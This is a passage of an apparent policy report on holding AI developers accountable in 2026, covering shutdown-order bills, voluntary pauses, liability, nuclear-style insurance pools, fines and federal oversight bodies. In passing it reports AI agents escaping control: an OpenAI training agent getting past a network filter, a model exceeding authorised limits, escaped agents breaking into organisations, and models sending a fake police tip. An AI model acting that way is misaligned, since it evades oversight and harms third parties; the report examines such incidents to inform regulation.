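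Homeland Security would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The agency knows hacking well, but it would need help to judge whether a model could assist in making a pathogen. The bill would let the department demand documents and testimony, and would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

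Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than the government, would carry out an order. Officials would check compliance through audits, operating data or inspections. Homeland Security would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving a service to an earlier version, which would matter to a hospital whose software depends on the model. The FRONTIER Act's orders, however, can target particular users or purposes. They also extend by default to modified versions, so a developer could not avoid an order by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

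A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order at the hearing, but can choose the hearing officer. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order follows it, except on constitutional claims. A suspension as short as Fable 5's could therefore end before a judge considered the evidence.

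An order under the Kill Switch Act has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, without waiting for a final version.

The European Commission already has a comparable power. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and it can fine a provider that refuses. It can evaluate the model first, discuss remedies with the company, and make the company's promises binding. The power applies to models on the European market, so a developer could leave Europe and keep running the model elsewhere.

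| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act | Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Covered incident outside testing | Breach of duties or serious systemic risk | Unspecified security concern |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | European Commission | Commerce Secretary |
| Evidence | Written finding for a final order | Determination that an incident occurred | Documents and evaluations | None given in the letter |
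| Technical means | Left to the developer | Required shutdown capability | Left to the provider | Left to Anthropic |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | None | None fixed | None announced |
| Court | Federal district court, after a final order | Federal appeals court | EU courts | Ordinary lawsuit |

Neither American bill was close to a vote in late November. Lieu wanted his to pass before the session ended in January, but it was still in committee. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

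### The pauses that companies chose

Most halts in 2026 were the companies' own decisions. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results, until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

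On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

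A company can react within hours, even to events that fit no legal definition. The agent that questioned a chatbot had hurt nobody, so an official might have struggled to justify an order. But OpenAI also decided what counted as a pause and when to resume. It said it would end the September pause once it was confident that it had added enough safeguards. METR and Redwood had been inside the company to study the Hugging Face attack, not to supervise a pause, and OpenAI did not sign its agreements with outside evaluators until November. A cloud provider might have seen whether the chips were in use, but it had no duty to tell anyone.

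A law could make these voluntary pauses easier to check without slowing them down. It could require a developer that stops work after an incident to tell a regulator what it had stopped and what would have to change before work resumed. The developer would then have to send evidence of those changes before resuming.

### How regulators grounded the 737 MAX

The first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened off Indonesia in October 2018. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. The agency relied on a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019.

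China and Indonesia grounded the MAX the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union acted on 12 March, while the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada followed on 13 March, after satellite data showed similarities between the two flights. The FAA grounded the aircraft later that day, citing the satellite data and new evidence from the crash site.

China acted because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months, while the FAA waited for evidence that the crashes were linked. No MAX crashed in the two days between their decisions, but passengers bore the risk during that time. The country that knows a manufacturer best can be among the last to stop it, and the same could happen with AI. Other governments could block a model within their borders, as foreign regulators did with the MAX, but they could not stop the developer from using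 it in its own country.

The American grounding lasted 20 months. When the FAA lifted it in November 2020, it set conditions for returning the aircraft to service. Boeing's software had to compare readings from two sensors instead of relying on one, airlines had to change some wiring and retrain pilots in simulators, and each stored aircraft needed a test flight. The FAA also inspected newly built aircraft itself instead of leaving the job to Boeing's staff. Europe lifted its grounding in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

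The FRONTIER Act would bring AI closer to this practice by requiring every order to state the conditions for lifting it. Those conditions will be harder to write than Boeing's, because a developer that retrains a model after an escape often cannot show that the cause is gone. Boeing's engineers knew which software had pushed the plane's nose down and could show that the new version behaved differently. For AI models, restoring access in stages would therefore be safer than restoring it all at once.

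### The fear of political abuse

A president could use the power to stop dangerous models against a company he dislikes. The Cato Institute warns that officials with wide discretion could censor developers whose models produce content they dislike, and it cites the administration's treatment of Anthropic. Before the June order, the government had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, according to Rozenshtein. These facts don't prove a political motive, but one was hard to rule out because the government sent a confidential letter without detailed reasons.

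Cato wants a clear threshold, a named agency, the burden of proof on the government, and a judge involved before any shutdown. The FRONTIER Act partly meets these demands by naming the official and putting the burden of proof on him at the hearing. It also requires him to send each order to Congress within three days. The Act would be the only legal route for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one against Fable 5 would then be unenforceable if that risk were a substantial part of the reason for it. An official could try to avoid this by citing a different reason, such as ordinary national security.

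A numerical threshold helps less than Cato suggests because, although it is easy to apply after a disaster, an official acting before one still has to estimate whether a model could kill 50 people. The demand for a judge is more useful. Cato concedes that legal protections can slow the response to an incident, but American judges already approve urgent search warrants by telephone. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately and require a judge to confirm the order within three days. The public would lose little protection, and a company would not have to wait up to 45 days.

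An official can also abuse the power to suspend a model by sparing a favoured company. Boeing's chief executive telephoned President Trump the day before the FAA grounded the MAX to assure him the plane was safe. The FAA said it based its decision on the evidence. When an agency decides not to act, however, courts rarely review the decision. The FRONTIER Act would have verification organisations refer imminent dangers to the Secretary, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not mention any duty for the Secretary to respond. If the Secretary had to give written reasons for refusing to act, Congress could question them.

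### Why nobody can recall published weights

All of these orders work best on a model that runs only on computers its developer controls, because the developer can stop it from answering. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run a copy that doesn't need to contact the developer, so withdrawing the original does not stop the copy. Users can also train the copy further to remove its safeguards.

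In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. About a week later, someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

An order could still stop official downloads and make large hosting companies remove a model. The biggest models also need expensive chips to run, so pressure on data centres could limit their large-scale use. But the FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights would probably be outside that group, and one in another country would be even harder to reach. Anthropic says the models that could reproduce Fable 5's exploit code included Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights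 of several Kimi models.

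## Fines, lawsuits, insurance and criminal charges

A shutdown order may prevent a model's next attack, but a hospital that has already lost its computers needs a court that can order someone to compensate it. Lawsuits, fines and prison sentences come after the damage, so they prevent harm only if companies expect them and take more care beforehand.

The Trump administration favours relying on liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and hinted at consequences for those that don't. But there are few precedents on who has to pay when an AI agent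 causes harm by itself, or on how careful its developer has to be.

### Negligence and strict liability

Most American injury claims rest on negligence. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, a victim generally has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that the victim suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the failure caused the injury.

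In 1947, Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for deciding whether a precaution is reasonable. It is reasonable if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on better isolation for a test to cut the chance of a $100 million break-in from 5% to 1%. The expected loss would fall by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million. That is more than the precaution costs, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent under this formula.

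Under a negligence rule, a developer that buys the isolation is not liable if the break-in happens anyway, so the victim bears the loss. Under strict liability the developer pays even then. It would still buy the isolation, but it would also have to count the remaining $1 million of expected harm, so the test would be worth running only if it brought in more than $3 million. Negligence already gives the developer a reason to run the test safely, and strict liability adds a reason not to run it at all if it would bring in too little.

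American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that courts should treat advanced AI the same way, because developers themselves say their safeguards are imperfect. Judges and juries would then not have to work out from the latest research what a careful developer would have done. DT Next's *Product liability* compares a developer to the owner of a tiger, who must pay if it bites a neighbour, however well he trained or guarded it.

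The tiger comparison fits an agent that escapes from a test better than a model that millions of people use to write emails. Courts usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that threaten physical harm, but most of the 2026 break-ins exposed or damaged data. Early aviation shows how the law might develop. In the 1920s, many American states made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, but most dropped the rule as flying became safer and more common. A legislature could likewise apply strict liability to the riskiest uses of AI, such as testing agents for hacking ability, and negligence rules to ordinary uses.

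### When the harm is larger than the company

Both rules work only if the company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. Its shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is at most $0.5 billion a year, compared with $5 billion for society.

If the developer could remove the risk for $1 billion a year, society would gain five times the cost. But shareholders would pay $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $500 million, so they would be better off taking the risk. Even perfect courts would not change this, because bankruptcy limits what a court can collect.

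A much larger developer has more to lose, but its market value overstates what it could pay. Investors value AI companies mostly for their expected future profits, and a disaster could wipe out those expectations long before a court ordered any payment. Nobody would be left to sue if AI caused human extinction, the worst outcome that signatories of the 2023 extinction statement had in mind.

### Punitive damages for near misses

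Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should use punitive damages, which a defendant pays in addition to compensation, to charge AI developers for the risk of catastrophe. Damages for an actual catastrophe could be too large to collect, so courts would charge a company for that risk when it causes a smaller accident and can still pay.

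The developer in the last example leaves $4.5 billion a year out of its calculations, the difference between society's expected loss and its own. Suppose its models also cause ordinary break-ins that cost victims an average of $90 million a year. If courts made the developer pay punitive damages of 50 times the compensation, those damages would average $4.5 billion a year. For a break-in that did $2 million of damage, it would pay $100 million on top of compensation. Weil would impose higher punitive damages when the precautions that would have stopped the small accident would also have done most to prevent a catastrophe. He also wants strict liability for some AI harms, and compulsory insurance.

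American constitutional law is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation, and said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case. Juries may consider harm that the conduct could have caused, which helps Weil a little, but courts would probably still reject punitive damages of 50 times the compensation. Punitive damages also usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil wants to drop that requirement.

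Even if the law allowed such awards, somebody would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert put the annual risk at 1% and another at 0.01%, the awards based on their estimates would differ by a factor of a hundred, and a jury could not easily choose between them. A regulator could publish an estimate for all courts to use, but the system would then depend on the kind of official judgement that supporters of liability hope to avoid.

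The proposal also depends on a small accident happening before the large one and resembling it. A break-in by escaped agents is some evidence about the risk of a worse escape, but little evidence about whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A developer that could owe 50 times the damage would also have a much stronger reason to hide an accident, so the awards would have to come with heavier penalties for concealment.

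Still, Weil's idea fits the Hugging Face attack better than ordinary damages do. The attack did its victim little harm, but it revealed a lot about how badly a developer could lose control. Ordinary damages would make OpenAI pay only for that harm.

### How nuclear operators share the bill

Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per plant, while a government study estimated that a severe accident could cause $7 billion. Equipment makers threatened to leave the business. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 let the industry go ahead by guaranteeing compensation up to a limit and capping liability at that amount.

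The Act in effect sends every claim to the plant's operator. If a faulty valve causes an accident, victims can still sue the manufacturer, but the operator's insurance covers whoever is liable. In a serious accident, the operator must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims need to prove only that the accident harmed them, not that anyone was careless.

The money comes from two sources. Each site must have $500 million of private insurance. If claims go above that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, including owners who had nothing to do with the accident. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the calculation is:

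- shared payments: 95 × $158 million = about $15.0 billion;
- a possible 5% surcharge for claims and legal costs: about $0.8 billion;
- the site's own insurance: $0.5 billion.

The fund therefore comes to about $16.3 billion. Most of it would be collected from reactor owners only after an accident, at no more than about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting everything would take more than six years. Operators owe nothing above the cap. Congress has promised to do what is necessary to compensate victims fully, but it has not said who would pay.

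The scheme has never been severely tested. Insurers paid roughly $71 million over the Three Mile Island accident, so the other operators contributed nothing. The Fukushima disaster in Japan is a better guide to the cost of a severe accident. The plant's operator has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times the American fund at recent exchange rates.

The cap is a subsidy, because operators pay no premium for the harm above it. Economists disagree about its size, which depends on the probability of an accident much worse than any in American history. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. Some earlier estimates were tens of millions of dollars per reactor. In return, victims get a fund that pays without proof of carelessness. Without the Act, an operator might go bankrupt.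 The shared payments are easier to defend than the cap, because they give each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

### Insurance and a pool for AI developers

Insurers can discourage dangerous behavior before an accident by charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them. But they have to be able to estimate the risk, and many have been moving to limit their coverage of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators to approve AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

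Some companies sell specialised AI insurance. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London insurance market in 2025 that pay when an AI product performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links its insurance to AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents that the National Law Review suggests companies follow. These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI, and their payout limits are far below the cost of a catastrophe.

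Frontier developers have little insurance for the largest risks. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than 0.1% of the losses from a $500 billion disaster.

Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. They have almost no record of past losses, and a model's behaviour can change with each update. The experts on Keith's panel also pointed out that companies' systems may share weaknesses. An insurer can cover thousands of houses against fire because they seldom burn on the same day, but if thousands of businesses use the same model, one flaw could produce all their claims at once.

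The panel also considered compulsory insurance modelled on Price-Anderson. A pool for AI developers would need a law that required every large developer to join, since the safest ones would gain least by volunteering. It would need rules for deciding when an AI model caused a loss, which is harder than detecting a radiation leak, and a way to cover losses when investigators can't tell whose model was involved. It would also need a regulator to check that members could pay, because an accident bad enough to trigger the payments might ruin share prices across the industry.

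Another problem is that few developers would share the bill. If there were ten, each would owe about $1.6 billion to match the nuclear fund and $50 billion to cover a $500 billion disaster. The largest developers could probably pay the first amount, but the second would bankrupt some of them. Developers of openly published models would be especially hard to include, since they may earn little from each copy and cannot control what people do with it. A pool could therefore pay for incidents like a large hospital attack, but governments would still have to prevent or pay for the worst ones.

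If Congress created a pool, it should at first leave out the liability cap used for nuclear power. The company that caused the accident could be liable until its assets ran out, while the others paid only their fixed shares. AI companies are already building without a cap, which weakens the usual argument that nobody would build without one.

### What victims can prove today

Federal hacking law is hard to apply to AI agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000, but generally only if someone broke in intentionally. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that this is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. A person who did that on purpose could face charges, but it is hard to identify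 anyone at Anthropic who intended it. Weil warns that current law may hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

Civil claims can probably hold companies responsible for what their AI does. Courts tend to treat software as a tool of whoever uses it, so a company can't escape liability by claiming that its agent acted independently. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour what its chatbot had told a customer, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers. Victims can also claim negligence, though American courts often refuse such claims when the only loss is financial.

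In May 2025, in the most important ruling on a developer's liability so far, a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one of the company's characters and killed himself. The ruling suggests that courts may treat an AI application as a product, which opens the way to claims about defective design. But the judge decided only that the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let a job applicant argue that the seller of an AI hiring tool could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent.

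Lawsuits over the break-ins of 2026 are at an early stage. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. Dickinson Wright reports that the attorney general wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If the court agreed, a judge would do much of what a licensing agency does, but with far fewer experts.

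If the hospitals in the earlier example sued, the case might take years, but they could use the court to obtain the company's internal documents, which few outside auditors could demand. The engineers' warning and the two-page summary would be strong evidence of negligence. The company would answer that the criminal group caused the damage by misusing the model, and the hospitals would have to show that the engineers had predicted exactly this misuse.

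Contracts could shift some of the cost to customers. One large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. A hospital that never signed the contract could still sue the developer. But a small company that runs an agent under those terms could end up paying for a defect it could not have found.

European liability law also has gaps. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, prompted partly by harm during testing, before a product was on sale, in the recent incidents. A revised EU directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but it compensates only individuals, for injury and for some damage to property and data, so a company in Hugging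 Face's position could not use it.

### Bills that would change what a victim must prove

The CLAIM Act would help victims most. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft on 7 October, and Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. A victim would have to show that an AI system caused harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had done it. The developer would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care, and victims could still sue under state law.

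This handles the fake police tip well, because nobody has to find a careless employee. But many acts are unlawful only when done with a certain intent. Opening the wrong file by mistake, for example, is not hacking. Unless the final text settles this, courts would have to decide whether to ignore intent or infer it from an agent's logs, and developers would fight hard over the answer.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, covers only hacking but adds criminal penalties. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. The federal and state attorneys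 general could also ask courts to stop the conduct.

Proving knowledge should be easy for frontier models, since developers publish the results of their own hacking tests. The phrase "had reason to know" also means that a developer could not protect itself by skipping those tests. The two sides would argue in court over what counts as a reasonable safeguard, as in a negligence case. The rule for operators is less clear because the bill applies recklessness to software, while the term normally means that a person knew of a risk and ignored it.

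Two older proposals would treat AI more like other products. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would allow claims for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March 2026 would add strict liability claims. It would also bar enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could weaken clauses like "solely responsible", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

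Critics think such laws would delay American products and make them worse. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools instead of staying ahead of other countries. This worry is more convincing for the AI LEAD Act, which extends to emotional distress, than for a law about computer break-ins, which would only make developers pay for losses that the computers' owners now bear.

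| Mechanism | Who answers | For what | To whom | On what evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | Developer or user | Harm caused by carelessness | Victim, through a court | Internal documents, expert witnesses | Compensation |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Harm from conduct unlawful for a person | Victim, through a federal claim | Proof of what the system did | Compensation, even if the developer was careful |
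| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer or operator | Hacking, after poor safeguards or knowing use | Courts, prosecutors and attorneys general | Hacking tests, records of safeguards | Damages, court orders, criminal penalties |
| Price-Anderson Act | Plant operator, then all operators | Harm from a nuclear accident | Victims | Proof that the accident caused the harm | Compensation up to the cap |

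None of these AI bills is likely to pass soon. The National Law Review expects Democrats to press for developer liability once they control Congress, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

### Prison for developers

Murphy says the hacking bill would make the heads of AI companies develop responsibly or face prison. Even if a company were guilty, prosecutors seeking to imprison its chief executive would normally have to prove what she herself knew and what she failed to do, unless Congress also adopted the stricter *Park* doctrine from food law.

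Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would punish employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised model (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). It would be much easier for a prosecutor to prove that someone switched off the logs than that a model was unreasonably dangerous. The final text would need an exception for an engineer who switches off a faulty monitor to repair it.

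But nobody in the hospital example disabled anything. If the model was authorised, Khanna's offences would not cover the manager who softened the warning or the chief executive who approved the launch. The offences would apply more easily to a junior engineer who disabled a safeguard under pressure than to the executive who applied the pressure, unless the law also punished ordering someone to disable a safeguard or knowingly allowing it.

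Khanna would also make it a crime against humanity to deploy an AI model that destroys civilian populations. In international law, that crime involves a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the accused must know about the attack. A developer that caused mass deaths by accident would not fit this definition. Dropping the knowledge requirement would extend the crime to much less deliberate wrongs. Khanna's requirement that companies buy extensive liability insurance before releasing a model would probably affect their daily decisions more than the criminal charge, if any insurer would sell it.

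Developers could face up to 20 years in prison under the Sanders-Casar bill on superintelligence, according to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI*. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) criticises the bill's broad definition. The threat of prison makes that problem more serious, because developers should be able to tell from the text whether their models are legal.

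### Fines measured in minutes of revenue

Most AI laws in force rely on fines, which don't require an injured victim or proof that a model caused harm. But a fine deters a company only if it is large compared with what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much it earns. Axios reported on 29 September 2026 that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, while The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion in August. Such figures are usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, and no auditor has checked these two. The table uses both as if they were a full year's revenue.

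| Law or bill | Maximum fine | At $70 billion a year | At $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 7.5 and 23 minutes | 13 and 39 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days | 11 days |
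| AI Kill Switch Act, lower rate | $2 million a day | 15 minutes for each day | 26 minutes for each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, higher rate | $20 million a day | 2.5 hours for each day | 4.4 hours for each day |

The EU fine is based on the previous year's revenue, so it equals 11 days of current revenue only if revenue has stayed level. If a company's revenue has since doubled, the fine would be about five and a half days' worth.

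The American fines are far too small to matter by themselves. If the company that promised two weeks of outside testing released its model after three days, and the model added just 1% to revenue of $70 billion a year, launching 11 days early would bring in about $21 million. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so the company would keep about $20 million of that revenue even if California were certain to catch it. However, a court might find several violations, and the bad publicity could cost more than the fine.

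The Kill Switch Act's higher rate is more serious, but paying it could still be cheaper than obeying. A developer with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in about $192 million a day. If more than about a tenth of that comes from the model under a shutdown order, the developer would lose more by switching it off than by paying the $20 million fine. A judge could remove the option of paying instead of obeying by ordering the shutdown and jailing executives who refused. Congress could also set the fine as a percentage of revenue, as the EU does, so that it grew with the company.

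## Which public officials are in charge, and who oversees them

Fines, licences and shutdown orders need an official who is willing to use them. In the hospital example, parliament could at least call the technology minister back to explain her assurances. In the United States, it is unclear whom Congress should call, because at least four federal bodies work on frontier AI and no law makes any of them responsible for its safety.

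### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge. It is meant to coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who is also a member of it.

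The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the force will leave companies mainly responsible for managing risks. It will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements that agencies can make under existing law. The White House can extend the force's work or hand it to an agency.

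Neither Trump's announcement nor the reported charter gives the force any power to demand documents, fine a company or stop a model. On 9 October the force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but only an agency run by one of its members could have penalized them for ignoring that instruction.

Clayton knows how a regulator works. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, when it brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. But he already has a demanding job coordinating the country's intelligence agencies, which he started only in August.

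Clayton's instructions are a bigger problem than his workload. He told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and that leading would help the United States deal with the dangers, particularly those from its adversaries. That argument is reasonable for foreign hackers but poor for OpenAI's escaped agents, which came from a company that was already among the leaders. An official responsible for winning a race will also tend to neglect its dangers, because everyone can see when a Chinese model overtakes an American one, while a weak safeguard may go unnoticed until it fails.

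### The Justice Department, Commerce and the Federal Trade Commission

The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it set up in a memo of 13 October and announced on 5 November. National Law Review lists its six jobs:

- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI;
- preventing its offices from running conflicting investigations;
- recommending enforcement priorities;
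- dealing with Clayton's force and other agencies;
- taking over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinating the department's civil lawsuits on AI;
- writing guidance on prosecutions and companies' compliance, and advising on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

The Associate Attorney General and an Associate Deputy Attorney General lead it, and the FBI is a member. Unlike Clayton's force, it belongs to a department that can put people in prison. The memo covers foreign states, criminal organisations and companies that break the law, so an American developer could be a target. But the department created the earlier task force in January to challenge state AI laws in court, so the same group will help decide whether to prosecute developers and whether to sue the states that regulate them.

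If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle. The memo does not expressly require the task force's approval, but the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the extra step to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case.

Most of the government's civilian experts on testing models work in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which can test a model only if the developer agrees. The department stopped Claude Fable 5 in June under the Commerce Secretary's export-control powers. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Gillibrand's office, senators accepted that the security concern may have been real but objected that Commerce and Anthropic had settled the matter out of public view. Congress delegated the export-control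 powers to the department, so Congress has good reason to ask how officials used them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the clearest power to investigate. It can compel companies to hand over documents and sue those that deceive or unfairly harm consumers, though it usually can't fine a company for a first offence under its general law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Four days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, became a vice chair of Clayton's force, so he is now investigating the companies while helping to run an effort to keep them ahead of foreign competitors.

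| Body | Main purpose | Published powers | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Keep the US in the lead; report on risks | None over companies | The president and his chief of staff |
| Justice Department task force | Coordinate enforcement on AI | The department's power to prosecute and sue | Attorney General; courts in each case |
| Commerce's testing centre | Test models, develop standards | None to compel tests | Commerce Secretary |
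| Federal Trade Commission | Protect consumers and competition | Demand documents, sue | Its commissioners; courts |

Officials' own interests also need watching. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned over reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. Lau and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the directors to do so. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. Investigators have not established any such influence, and a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in the case of one large Nvidia customer. But Lutnick's department decides which chips may go to China, and the FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary shut down models.

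### What Congress can do before it passes a law

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The new majority takes over on 3 January 2027 and will then be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents.

Without that power, Democrats could mostly write letters. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and 18 colleagues asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to hold hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The group also sent the companies 23 questions to answer by 24 August, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Neither chief executive had replied publicly when MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* appeared. In September, ten representatives from both parties asked House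 leaders to take up AI safety bills immediately. Johnson cancelled the next day's votes and the House left early for its election recess, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

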